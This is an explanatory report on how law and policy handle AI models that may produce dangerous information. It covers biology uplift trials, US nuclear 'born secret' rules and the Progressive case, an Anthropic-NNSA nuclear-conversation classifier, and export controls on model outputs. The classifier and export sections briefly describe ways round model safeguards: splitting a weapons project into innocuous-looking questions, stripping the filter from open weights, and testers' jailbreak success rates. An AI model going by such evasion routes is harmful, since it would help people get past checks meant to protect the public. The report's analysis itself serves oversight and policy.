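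Even on computer-based tasks, people using models often did worse than the models could do alone. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices with access to models. On at least one test, a broad set of very difficult questions, novices with models did better, scoring 27.8% compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. That result is less reliable than the others because some participants had found questions from the set online.

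METR points out that a trial like Active Site's measures the combined effect of the model's ability and the participants' ability to use it. Uplift could therefore rise without any change in the model if people learn to use models better or other companies build tools that make them easier to use. METR also says it is not yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of models in the real world. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory, which a novice acting alone would have to set up, but participants had only eight weeks and could not ask anyone for help.

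Laboratory trials also go out of date quickly. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was under way. METR proposes running a large trial about twice a year and using the results to check whether quicker tests are reliable. This would not work well for open-weight models, because a developer can't withdraw one if a later trial shows it is dangerous.

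### Experts may gain more

Critics of the novice trials argue that the trials study the wrong people. Even a large improvement may leave a novice far from able to do anything dangerous, while someone with training may need help with only one or two steps. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university-level biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists in a neighbouring field could use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge. Experts in the subject would be more likely to gain speed and help with troubleshooting than entirely new abilities.

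There is some evidence that a model adds to what people can do with an internet search, but all of it comes from written exercises. In an early trial with GPT-4, OpenAI asked 50 biology experts and 50 students to do tasks related to biological threats. Experts with access to the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. In 2026, Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates on planning for a catastrophic biological scenario. They scored 0.64 on average with its Claude Mythos Preview model and 0.37 with the internet alone, a significant difference. Even their best plans were not fully workable.

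Laboratory trials with experts would be harder to run than trials with novices. METR notes that expert teams are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when the work is new than when it follows an established procedure. Research with dangerous applications also needs closer supervision.

If such trials do take place, the ratio could be especially misleading. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of completing some dangerous project from 0.1% to 0.3% and a skilled team's from 40% to 50%. The novice's chance triples while the team's rises by a quarter, but the team gains 10 percentage points, 50 times as much as the novice. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that governments and other well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms but can do more with a small improvement. But novices far outnumber skilled teams, so the overall effect on risk also depends on how many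 people in each group would attempt such a project.

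## Nuclear secrecy and secrets assembled from public facts

Under US nuclear law, using only public information is a weak defence. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information by subject, regardless of who produced it or what sources they used. In 1979 the government used the Act to stop a magazine from printing an article that, according to its editors, contained only public material. That case is the closest precedent for a model that assembles a secret from public facts.

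### Restricted Data

The Act's term for this information is Restricted Data. It covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is for data that the government has declassified or moved to another category, so the term can cover data that anyone can find in a library.

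Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that the first draft of the 1946 act, which the 1954 act replaced, would have restricted technical information but not basic science. Legislators found it too difficult to separate the two, so the final version controlled both.

Most government secrets are secret because an official decided to classify them. Restricted Data needs no such decision, because information that fits the definition belongs to the category from the moment it exists. Quist calls it "born classified", and others say "born secret". The information doesn't have to belong to the government, so a private researcher could produce Restricted Data and have no right to keep it. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, conclude that this applies even to someone who works out weapon design information without seeing a classified source.

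The Energy Department's rules make the system look less automatic. eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) gives the text in force in July 2026. Officials presume that new information within the definition is classified until the department's classification director has assessed it. The director must consider, among other things, whether the information is so widely known, or so obvious to knowledgeable people, that classifying it would damage the whole programme's credibility. If significant doubt remains about the need for secrecy, the director cannot classify it. Officials generally presume that basic science is unclassified and that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are Restricted Data.

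Only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy can classify information that comes from private people without a government contract, and must do so in writing. The department must then publish a notice, which need not reveal any details. Quist reports that the first decision under this requirement came in June 2001 and concerned a laser process for separating isotopes.

These rules are hard to reconcile with the born-secret reading, under which a private design is Restricted Data before anyone in government has heard of it. The rules suggest that it becomes Restricted Data only when the Secretary signs a decision. A developer accused of releasing Restricted Data would rely on the rules, and a prosecutor would rely on the Act. Quist, writing about an earlier version of the rules, doubted that the Act lets officials leave information unclassified just because they are unsure about it.

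### Secrets made from unclassified parts

President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set the rules for most other government secrets. The order still defined those rules in August 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's announcement *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

| | Restricted Data | Secrets under Executive Order 13526 |
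|---|---|---|
| What makes information secret | Its subject | A decision by an authorised official, who must be able to describe the likely damage to national security |
| Information from private people | Covered | Covered only if they produced it for the government or the government owns or controls it |
| Time limit | None | Usually up to 25 years, with exceptions such as key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction |
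| Effect of a leak | Does not end the secrecy | Does not end the secrecy |

Under section 1.7(e) of the order, officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an "additional association or relationship". This relationship must meet the usual standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it.

Suppose the factory from the earlier example makes parts for a government programme, and an official puts its water use, its water per unit and its working days in one file. Anyone with the file could calculate the output of 100 units a day by division, though no single figure reveals it. The official could therefore classify the file if disclosing the output would damage national security. The rule can apply to gathered facts even before anyone has written down the conclusion.

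If a journalist collected the same three figures from public websites, the order would not let the government classify the journalist's notes, because the government doesn't own or control them and didn't commission them. The Atomic Energy Act would still apply if the notes concerned the design of a nuclear weapon. This difference between the order and the Act matters more than the compilation rule for a language model trained on public text by a private company.

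### Bomb designs from the open literature

In the 1960s the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, ran the Nth Country Experiment to test how far a country without a weapons programme could get using public information. It asked three physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb from published literature. When they needed an experimental result, they described the experiment and laboratory staff supplied a hypothetical result. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory's specialists apparently judged credible.

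The experiment is good evidence that trained people could produce a design largely from open sources. But the physicists also received results from simulated experiments, which a library could not have provided, and they never had to obtain the material or build anything. The government kept their work secret and later released only a heavily censored summary, although the physicists had started from public literature.

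John Aristotle Phillips made a similar point in 1976 with much less training. As a Princeton undergraduate, and by his own account a below-average physics student, he wrote a paper describing an atomic bomb design based on public information. He wanted to show that the government needed stronger safeguards on plutonium. Nobody built the bomb, so the paper is better evidence that a student could find and assemble much of the necessary information than that his design would have worked.

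Accounts of what happened to the paper differ. In many popular versions, the FBI seized it, while Zhang and Henderson write that the government classified it and made it illegal to distribute. Quist's account of disputes over privately produced Restricted Data covers cases from 1950 to 1979 but doesn't mention Phillips. This is some reason to doubt that the government took formal action, but not a strong one, because Quist doesn't present the list as complete. Under the born-secret reading, if the paper contained Restricted Data, it was secret as soon as Phillips wrote it, without any government action. Some writers may mean only this by "classified".

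### The Progressive case

In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the government's nuclear programme, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. Quist reports that the magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

In February 1979, an editor at *The Progressive*, a political magazine, sent the Energy Department an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, and asked the department to verify the technical details. Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and that publishing it would injure the United States. They offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

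Judge Warren (1979) set out both sides' arguments in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. The editors said that any diligent person could find the same information. The government replied that much of it had never appeared in print, and that whether a given fact was public did not settle the matter anyway. It said the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Bethe gave evidence for the government this time and stated that the public literature did not reveal the design described in the article.

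Warren sided with the government. He found that public sources suggested several possible designs, but none correctly described the type that the United States used. He also gave weight to the skill Morland needed to recognise which information was relevant, ask the right questions and make good guesses. As a comparison, he cited the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

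He worried that the article could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not think it would let someone build one in a basement, because building one takes heavy industry and a team of capable scientists. In the terms of the uplift studies, he was asking how much the article would help a skilled and well-equipped team.

It is less clear that Warren endorsed the argument about combining public facts. He found that the article contained concepts that were not in the public realm, but did not establish how Morland arrived at each one. Zhang and Henderson say that Morland interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees. The ruling supports restricting synthesis if he inferred the missing concepts from public facts, but the case was closer to an ordinary leak if an insider inadvertently revealed them.

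Warren urged both sides to accept mediation and said he would issue an injunction if either refused. The resulting order, quoted in *U.S. v. The Progressive*, barred the magazine and Morland from disclosing anything in the article that the Secretary of Energy had designated as Restricted Data. Warren believed it was the first order of its kind against a publication in American history.

The order did not last long. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts that other newspapers published the information and the government gave up. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only that the appeals court dismissed the case on 1 October. Morland's article appeared in November.

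The case is a weak precedent. Warren made a preliminary ruling about which side was likely to win, other courts do not have to follow it, and no appeals court decided whether he was right. The case matters mainly because there is no better precedent, since Quist knew of no other case in which the government had sued a private party to protect Restricted Data.

### Does a model communicate?

Zhang and Henderson argue that the Act could also cover language models. They see "a high chance" of liability if a model gave instructions for a nuclear weapon, even instructions synthesised from public sources. They add that officials could subpoena a developer to examine a model's output, and that the Attorney General could seek an injunction against anyone about to break the Act.

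The main criminal provision, the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, applies to anyone who possesses, controls or has access to Restricted Data and "communicates, transmits, or discloses" it to another person. A model is not a legal person, so a court would have to decide which human or company communicated the data.

With a closed-weight model, the developer is the most obvious party to have communicated the information, because its servers send the answer to the user. Warren held that publishing in a magazine counts as communicating, and sending an answer to a customer looks similar. But the magazine's editors had the article in front of them, whereas a developer may not know that the answer exists. The developer also may not have had "possession" of a conclusion that the model generated only during the conversation. A prosecutor could reply that the developer controls the whole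 system, including its output.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and a user may generate the answer years later on a private computer, so the developer never sends the answer to anyone. Zhang and Henderson suggest that the weights themselves might then be born secret if they contain retrievable nuclear information. They treat closed models differently because the developer can filter their output, so perhaps only the answers would be Restricted Data.

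This argument works best for memorised text. If weights contained a secret weapon design the way Llama 3.1 70B contains the first Harry Potter book, they would plausibly "incorporate" it, as the statute puts it. The argument is much weaker for a model that contains only general science and works out the design when prompted, because if its weights were Restricted Data, it would be hard to explain why physics textbooks were not.

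Zhang and Henderson want the government to test both open-weight models that may contain nuclear information and systems that could use tools to reconstruct it. They note that the second kind raises the question of when synthesised information becomes classified.

### Who has reason to believe?

Communicating or acquiring Restricted Data is a crime only if the prosecution proves a particular state of mind. A different test applies to disclosures by people with government connections, which *42 USC 2277* punishes with a fine.

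| Offence | Who can commit it | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating, with intent | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life imprisonment and a $100,000 fine |
| Communicating, with reason to believe | Anyone | Reason to believe that someone will use the data in either of these ways | Ten years and a $50,000 fine |
| Acquiring | Anyone | The same intent as for the first offence | Life imprisonment and a $100,000 fine |
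| Disclosing to an unauthorised person | Present and former government employees, contractors and licensees, and some of their employees | Knowing disclosure, with at least reason to believe that the data is Restricted Data and the recipient is unauthorised | $12,500 fine |

A user who asks out of curiosity and receives Restricted Data would not be guilty of acquiring it, because that offence requires a hostile purpose. A commercial developer is unlikely to intend harm either, so the second offence matters most.

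Zhang and Henderson think this requirement might be easy to meet. They argue that Warren more or less assumed the editors had reason to expect harm once he had decided the article was dangerous. Some developers have also warned publicly that their models might soon help people develop weapons, and a prosecutor could cite those warnings against them.

But the editors had received a much more specific warning. A government lawyer telephoned them about the article, and a senior official then met the magazine's representatives and explained the expected harm. A developer's general statement about future models is much weaker evidence about one answer to one user, especially because the offence concerns data that someone "will" use harmfully. A developer would be closer to the editors' position if government testers had shown it a specific dangerous answer and it had then released the model unchanged.

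This discourages developers from testing their models carefully and publishing the results, because the results give prosecutors evidence and a developer that never tests can say it had no reason to expect harm. A court might not accept deliberate ignorance as an excuse, but a developer cannot be sure of that in advance. Zhang and Henderson propose that the government publish clear thresholds and testing guidance, which would help developers, particularly small companies without contacts in government.

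The last offence in the table might apply to developers with federal contracts, because they could count as contractors. The prosecution would not have to show that the company expected any harm to the country, but it would still have to show that the company disclosed the data knowingly, which is difficult if no employee saw the model's answer.

### Does a wrong answer count as data?

The statutory definition of Restricted Data doesn't mention accuracy, so "all data concerning" weapon design could in principle include a design that would never work. That reading seems too broad, because the Energy Department's rules require a reasonable expectation that release would cause "undue risk", and a hopelessly wrong design would usually cause none. Warren also relied on Morland's description being more accurate than anything already in print.

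Models often produce something in between. Suppose that public sources leave eight equally plausible approaches to a problem, and a team investigates them one at a time. On average, it needs 4.5 attempts to find the right one. If a model recommends one approach and is right half the time, a team that starts with the recommendation needs only 3 attempts on average. An answer that is wrong half the time therefore still saves a third of the work, which is the sort of help that worried Warren. If the model were right only one time in eight, its recommendation would be no better than a random choice, even though it would sometimes be correct.

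This suggests that a model's reliability matters more than whether one answer is correct. A prosecutor with a single transcript might have trouble showing that the answer was more than a lucky guess. A developer may also struggle to learn whether an answer is right. The Energy Department's rules forbid people with access to Restricted Data from confirming whether suspected secrets in the open literature are accurate, because doing so could cause more damage than the original publication. The editors of *The Progressive* learned that their article was broadly accurate partly because the government went to court to stop it.

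### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block publication in advance. The free-speech objection is particularly strong against a ban on synthesis, because someone who combines public facts is stating their own conclusion rather than passing on the government's secret, as someone who leaks a classified file does.

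How far this protection extends to AI is unsettled. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that it probably covers text that people create with language models, since the model is a tool for their speech, but that the model has no speech rights of its own. They think training algorithms are probably protected too, but weights probably are not. Their main precedent is *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about an encryption program that the government treated as a weapon under its export rules. As they describe it, the district court treated software as speech, but the appeals court did not extend this to object code, which instructs machines rather than communicating with people. Weights are arguably closer to object code. The government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could consider it.

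If Mark and Scher are right, the government would have more freedom to restrict the release of open weights than to restrict individual answers. That would suit regulators, who cannot undo a release of weights. Mark and Scher also expect courts to accept a requirement for approval before release, if it has proper procedural safeguards. The government would have to meet a much stricter test to justify a direct order not to publish certain information, showing a threat of direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

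Warren's opinion is still the best statement of the government's reply. He reasoned that if he wrongly stopped the magazine from publishing, someone could correct the mistake later, but nobody could undo a nuclear war. He compared the technical details to wartime troop movements, which the Supreme Court had suggested the government could keep out of print. He also saw no reason the public needed those details to debate nuclear policy.

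The comparison with troop movements is strained. An enemy can attack a troopship within hours of learning its route, whereas Warren accepted that a country would need major industry and many scientists to use Morland's article. The harm could be enormous and irreversible without being immediate. The reply is also much weaker once others can produce the same information. Zhang and Henderson ask whether governments should put more effort into controlling later stages of weapons development if ordinary people have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets. Controls on plutonium, which Phillips wanted to strengthen, would work even against someone who already had a design.

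### A filter for nuclear conversations

Private developers can restrict their own models' answers without raising most of these constitutional questions, because the First Amendment limits only the government. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had built a classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. The classifier is meant to distinguish conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

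The NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they could not freely share what they knew. After its staff had spent a year probing Claude models for weaknesses, the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and generated hundreds of artificial prompts to test it. The NNSA then checked whether the results matched the correct labels.

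The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%, which implies that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. CDO Magazine's *Anthropic, NNSA Develop AI Tool to Flag Nuclear Risk Conversations* (2025) gives the total as 300 prompts. That would make roughly 220 harmful and 80 harmless, with about 11 of the harmful ones missed.

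Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even if the classifier wrongly flagged nearly 4% of harmless prompts in general, it would have had about a 5% chance of flagging none of them in this test. Real traffic also contains far more harmless conversations than dangerous ones. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, and a developer screened 100,000 harmless conversations on nuclear subjects along with ten dangerous ones, about 99% of the flagged conversations would be harmless.

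The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real conversations, flagging some discussions of nuclear weapons prompted by events in the Middle East. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, recognised these as talk about the news. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic employees who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but the prompts were deliberately alarming. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) points to the harder problem of telling a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone trying to build a bomb.

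The classifier also doesn't resolve the legal question. It checks for signs of a dangerous conversation, limited to those the NNSA could share with a private company, so it probably can't determine whether an answer matches a real secret. It may miss a project that a user spreads over many ordinary-looking questions. Anthropic said it would share its approach with other leading developers, but people who run open-weight models on their own computers can leave the classifier out.

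## Export controls and the exclusions for published information

Under the Atomic Energy Act, information can be secret even if it is in a public library, but US export controls generally exclude information that is already public. A developer whose model gives technical help to a foreign user could therefore point to public sources as a defence. It is much less clear whether this defence covers an unpublished conclusion that the model worked out from those sources.

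### Arms rules and dual-use rules

The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other military items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" items with both civilian and military uses, such as advanced chips and some radios. Both sets of rules control information as well as objects.

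The ITAR call this information technical data. As of August 2026, eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* covers information "required for" any of ten activities, from designing a defence article to repairing it. The EAR's term is technology, meaning information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the statute underlying the EAR uses "necessary" instead of "required". The difference may matter because the EAR define "required" narrowly, as the part of the technology "peculiarly responsible" for the performance that puts an item on the control list. Instructions that apply equally to an ordinary version of the item would fall outside that definition.

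The table compares the main exclusions, most of which appear in Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview*.

| | Arms rules (ITAR) | Dual-use rules (EAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Public information | "Public domain": published and generally accessible through one of eight channels | "Published": available to the public with no restrictions on passing it on |
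| Public websites | Not among the eight channels | Expressly included |
| General principles | Scientific, mathematical and engineering principles that schools and universities commonly teach | Instruction in a catalogue course or its teaching laboratory |
| Fundamental research | At accredited US universities and colleges, if the field normally publishes its results | In any institution, if the researchers intend to publish and are free to do so |

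The ITAR's eight channels include bookstores, unrestricted subscriptions, public libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States. One channel covers release in any form, but only after the responsible government agency has approved it. The EAR are looser. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* introduces its channels with "such as", so they are only examples. A manuscript also counts as published when its author submits it to a journal for publication.

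The research exclusion can cover a scientist's results, but it may not cover the answers a model gives the scientist. Under BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the results are outside the EAR if the field usually shares its findings and the scientist has accepted no commercial or security restrictions on publishing them. The EAR apply again if the scientist decides to keep a result secret. The exclusion does not cover controlled technology that somebody else releases to the scientist for use in the research, and a model's answer may fit that description better.

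Both exclusions have exceptions. Stony Brook University warns that sending even public information to a country under sanctions may require a licence. The EAR also control certain files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool could use to make a firearm, even after someone has posted them online.

Other countries use a simpler test. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate their export controls, treats technology as "in the public domain" if it has been made available without restrictions on its further dissemination. Copyright does not count as a restriction. The European Union's dual-use regulation uses the same definition, and both also exempt basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application. Because the definition does not list specific channels of publication, a public website would normally qualify. But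 the technology itself must have been made available, so it is still unclear whether the exclusion covers a new conclusion drawn from published information. 3PB's *AI and Intellectual Property*, a note from a British barristers' chambers, also warns that a system built for a purpose like manufacturing efficiency can inadvertently generate outputs relevant to weapons.

### A drying time

Suppose the factory from the earlier example makes a coated bearing, and a control list covers bearings that run above a certain speed. The factory's output of 100 units a day may be confidential, but export controls probably don't cover it, because nobody needs that number to make a bearing.

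Suppose a foreign user asks a model how long the coating has to dry. The model finds the coating's thickness, 12 micrometres, on a supplier's public website. It finds the drying rate for such coatings, 2 micrometres an hour, in an article in a journal that public libraries hold. The model divides 12 by 2 and answers "six hours", a figure that appears in no document.

The first legal question is whether the content is controlled at all. SIPRI's *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models* explains that control lists cover items only when they meet specific technical specifications. Suppose the content is the drying time a factory uses when making a controlled high-speed bearing. The drying time is probably "required" technology under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if it is what allows the bearing to run so fast, but probably not if the factory dries its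 ordinary bearings in the same way.

The lawyer would then check whether the drying time had been published. If the journal article had stated that the coating takes six hours to dry, both exclusions would apply and the user's nationality would rarely matter. But only the two inputs are public. The journal qualifies under both sets of rules, whereas the website clearly qualifies only under the EAR. The legal result may therefore depend on whether anyone has published the drying time, even though it is very easy to calculate from the inputs.

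If no exclusion applies, the rules for a transfer depend on the recipient's nationality and location. In Just Security's examples, the same transfer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as an export to South Africa if the recipient is a South African in the United States, and be illegal for a Russian in Russia. A model rarely has reliable information about a user's nationality or location, and users can lie about both. Classifying one piece of technical information can also take an expert several hours, while a model answers in seconds.

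### A conclusion that nobody has published

In their Just Security article, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel of the Law Reform Institute give three reasons why these exclusions may not protect a developer. The most important is that synthesis and extrapolation can produce controlled information that was never published.

The best reply is that a deduction any competent reader could make adds nothing for the government to control. A foreign engineer who has both the website and the journal effectively already has the drying time. The ITAR's exclusion for general principles taught in schools strengthens this reply. Division is such a principle, so if both inputs are public, everything used to reach the answer is outside the definition of technical data.

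The wording of the rules counts against this reply but does not refute it. Both exclusions depend on whether information has been published or made available, and neither mentions what a reader could infer from it. An exclusion for everything that follows from public information would also be far too broad. It would cover even the proof of VP ≠ VNP, which mathematicians failed to find for decades. If a weapon design were equally hard to derive from public physics, it would be strange to treat the design as published.

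Limiting the exclusion to what a competent reader could work out would avoid that result, but it would require a standard of competence. Patent law has such a standard, which is whether an invention would have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field, but the export rules have no equivalent. Khawam and Schnabel cite no ruling on whether an easy deduction from published facts is itself published, so the argument on both sides rests on the text and purpose of the rules.

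The rules on classified information give some support to the developer's position, because they expressly cover compilations of unclassified facts and the ITAR and EAR definitions contain no similar provision. The exception for firearm files also supports the developer's position. A machine-ready file may contain little that a public drawing does not, but it saves its user considerable work. BIS wrote a specific exception to keep such files under control, which suggests that the ordinary rule would have released them.

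Khawam and Schnabel's view also has some support. Under the ITAR, helping a foreign person to design or make a defence article can be a controlled "defence service", separately from any technical data involved. DTAG (2012), an industry group that advises the State Department, reported that companies had heard by word of mouth of official opinions that instruction using only public-domain data could still be a defence service. The group objected that this "muddies the concept of public domain" and asked the department to publish such opinions. If the department still holds this view, a model that coached a foreign user through a military project could cause a problem for its developer even if all the information it gave was in the public domain. It is uncertain whether software can provide a service in this sense.

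The EAR once treated expertise similarly. Under the text in COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001), a person who gained knowledge or experience in the United States could release technology by applying it abroad. BIS later dropped that wording, so the current EAR give less support to the idea that applying skill to public facts is an export in itself.

The case for control gets stronger as the model contributes more. Treating the drying time as unpublished would restrict an answer that any engineer could calculate by hand, and would protect almost nothing. A connection like Swanson's between fish oil and Raynaud's disease is harder to judge, because specialists had missed it. Extrapolation supports Khawam and Schnabel's argument most clearly, because a new design that does not follow from the public sources cannot have been published with them, although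 it may also be wrong.

### Websites and leaks

Khawam and Schnabel's second reason is that some of the text a model learned from may not meet the legal definitions of public information. Much of that text came from websites, which the ITAR's list of channels does not mention.

Many people who apply the rules read the list more broadly. University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* tells researchers that the public domain includes websites with no access controls. This reading is sensible, because a rule against sharing what anyone can download would achieve little. But a university's guidance does not bind the State Department, and the item on the list that covers release "in any form" requires government approval. The disagreement is old. When DDTC proposed a new definition of public domain, Export Law Blog mocked the drafters for how little they seemed to know about the internet. Requiring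 approval before posting would also raise the free-speech objection that the government faced in the *Progressive* case.

The exclusions apply to information and not to particular copies of it, so where a model learned a fact matters less than whether a qualifying source contains it. A fact learned from an obscure forum is still in the public domain if a library book also contains it. It falls outside the exclusions, and creates a problem for the developer, only if no qualifying source exists.

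The ITAR and the EAR are most likely to give different results when information is leaked. Suppose an employee posts a confidential drawing on a forum without permission. An unapproved post does not fit any of the channels listed in the ITAR. The EAR's definition doesn't restrict who can make the information available, so a developer could argue that an unclassified drawing became "published" once anyone could download it. A model trained on the forum might then repeat the drawing lawfully under the EAR but unlawfully under the ITAR.

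Doubts about sources also affect deductions. The thickness of the bearing's coating appears only on a website. If the ITAR applied and DDTC read the list strictly, the developer could not even say that both inputs to the drying time were in the public domain.

### One answer to one person

The third reason, according to Khawam and Schnabel, is that a public chatbot writes an individual answer for one recipient, which is not the broad distribution that either exclusion requires. This responds to an argument a developer might make, that the chatbot's answers are publicly available because anyone can ask it.

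Public libraries, like language models, serve one reader at a time, and both the ITAR and the EAR treat information available in them as published. The ITAR also accept subscriptions that any individual can buy. If a model gave the same answer, such as a drying time, to everyone who asked, its developer could reasonably compare it to a reference service open to the public.

The comparison with a library is weak for most chatbots. A library holds the document before the reader arrives, whereas a model may generate the conclusion for one user and give the next user a different figure. Developers also ban some users and block some countries. Even if later answers counted as published, the first user would have received the information before it was public.

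This reason matters only when the content is new. A paragraph from a library book remains published information when an engineer copies it into a private email to a foreign colleague, and the same should be true when a model retrieves it. Khawam and Schnabel accept that many outputs will reproduce public information and qualify for the exclusions.

Read literally, the EAR's version would let a developer exempt new content, such as the drying time, from the rules by posting it on a public website, where every foreign competitor could read it. Oddly, sending the same figure privately to one of them might need a licence. The ITAR avoid this result only if they require approval before posting, which is the reading critics dislike.

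Open-weight models, which Khawam and Schnabel leave aside, complicate the argument further. The developer of such a model gives the whole public the same weights, but publishing weights from which someone could derive a drying time is not obviously the same as publishing the drying time. The earlier question about competent readers applies here too, with a computer as the reader.

### A test of four developers' models

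The Law Reform Institute tested whether models produce controlled information, working with an ITAR expert who had previously helped DDTC decide which items the arms rules cover. They asked publicly available models from four leading US developers about several categories of defence article. Every model produced information that would probably qualify as technical data in at least one category.

The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to get round the models' safeguards, so a determined user might obtain more. Khawam and Schnabel cite research in which professional testers got past such defences more than 70% of the time.

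The result is good evidence that the legal problem is not purely hypothetical, but weak evidence of how often it arises. The test would count as positive even if a model gave controlled information in one category and nothing useful in all the others. Khawam and Schnabel describe the test as a proof of concept, and they withhold the categories to avoid helping people evade the rules. This precaution is reasonable, but it prevents other experts from checking the classification.

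Nobody built anything from the answers to see whether they were accurate. Accuracy also matters legally, because it is hard to see how a design that doesn't work could be "required for" making a defence article. The article reporting the test doesn't describe any search for earlier publications, so the answers may have been retrieved from them, as GPT-5's solutions to the Erdős problems were. The test is therefore better evidence that models can produce what looks like technical data than that they do so by combining public facts.

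### Who is the exporter?

When a user abroad obtains controlled information from an American model, someone has to be responsible for the export. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" sending the item abroad. The ITAR use the word without defining it. Khawam and Schnabel argue that for a closed-weight model the foreign user is the recipient and the exporter is the company that develops and runs the model, because the company decides who gets access and which safeguards to install.

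BIS's past treatment of cloud computing gives developers a counterargument. In a 2009 advisory opinion, BIS considered whether companies that rent out computing power export the data their customers derive with it. According to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*, BIS concluded that the provider is not the exporter of transfers that a user initiates, as long as the provider does not itself export controlled software or technology. In 2014 a company asked BIS whether the same reasoning covered programs that customers use online without downloading them. Mayer Brown counts three BIS opinions on cloud computing and says companies have relied on them widely.

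A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is also data that a customer derives by using the developer's computers. This argument is strong if a user uploads a controlled drawing and asks for a summary, because the user supplied the technology. But it is weak if the user supplies only a question, because the technical content then comes from the developer's model, and the developer looks much more like a provider exporting its own technology.

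The opinions are also less secure than they were, because the Commerce Department treated remote access to two Anthropic models as an export in a June 2026 directive. But Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the department had lifted the restrictions by 30 June.

If the developer is the exporter, it may be liable even if it was not careless. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the government does not have to prove intent or knowledge. Khawam and Schnabel point out that a developer would not automatically escape liability even if a user tricked the model into answering. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation.

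Under the Atomic Energy Act, developers have a reason to avoid testing what their models can produce. Strict liability removes that reason, because ignorance is no defence in a civil case. But it also penalises developers for failures that no available safeguard would prevent. Refusing every question about aerospace, advanced manufacturing and other controlled fields would make a model much less useful, and foreign competitors might still answer the same questions.

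### Safety tests that may need a licence

A developer can only learn what a model reveals by trying to get the information out of it, and the attempt may break export controls. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of an American tester in Washington who sends results to a British colleague in California, which the rules treat as an export to the United Kingdom.

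Developers test whether their models could help people make biological weapons, and many of the leading experts are foreign nationals. The prompts, the model's answers and the final report could each contain controlled information. One round of testing might therefore need several authorisations from two agencies. An authorisation can take a month or more, while competition pushes developers to finish tests in weeks. Bloomfield and colleagues say that developers must therefore delay release, exclude foreign experts or risk a penalty.

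The exclusions for published information give little help to developers who test their models, because developers usually keep the test results confidential. Publishing the results could take them out of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), but it would also spread the dangerous information that the testers were looking for.

The ITAR are a much greater obstacle than the EAR. For some biological technology, the EAR require no licence for nationals of the Australia Group's 43 members, which cooperate against chemical and biological weapons and include most Western allies. A Canadian or British expert may therefore not need a licence. The EAR also have an exception for some government bodies that work on biological defence. The ITAR require authorisation for virtually every foreign recipient, and their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia leave out biological agents. But the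 ITAR cover only agents that someone has designed or modified for military purposes, so they should apply to fewer test questions. Both agencies can grant authorisations that last several years, which would reduce the delay after the first application.

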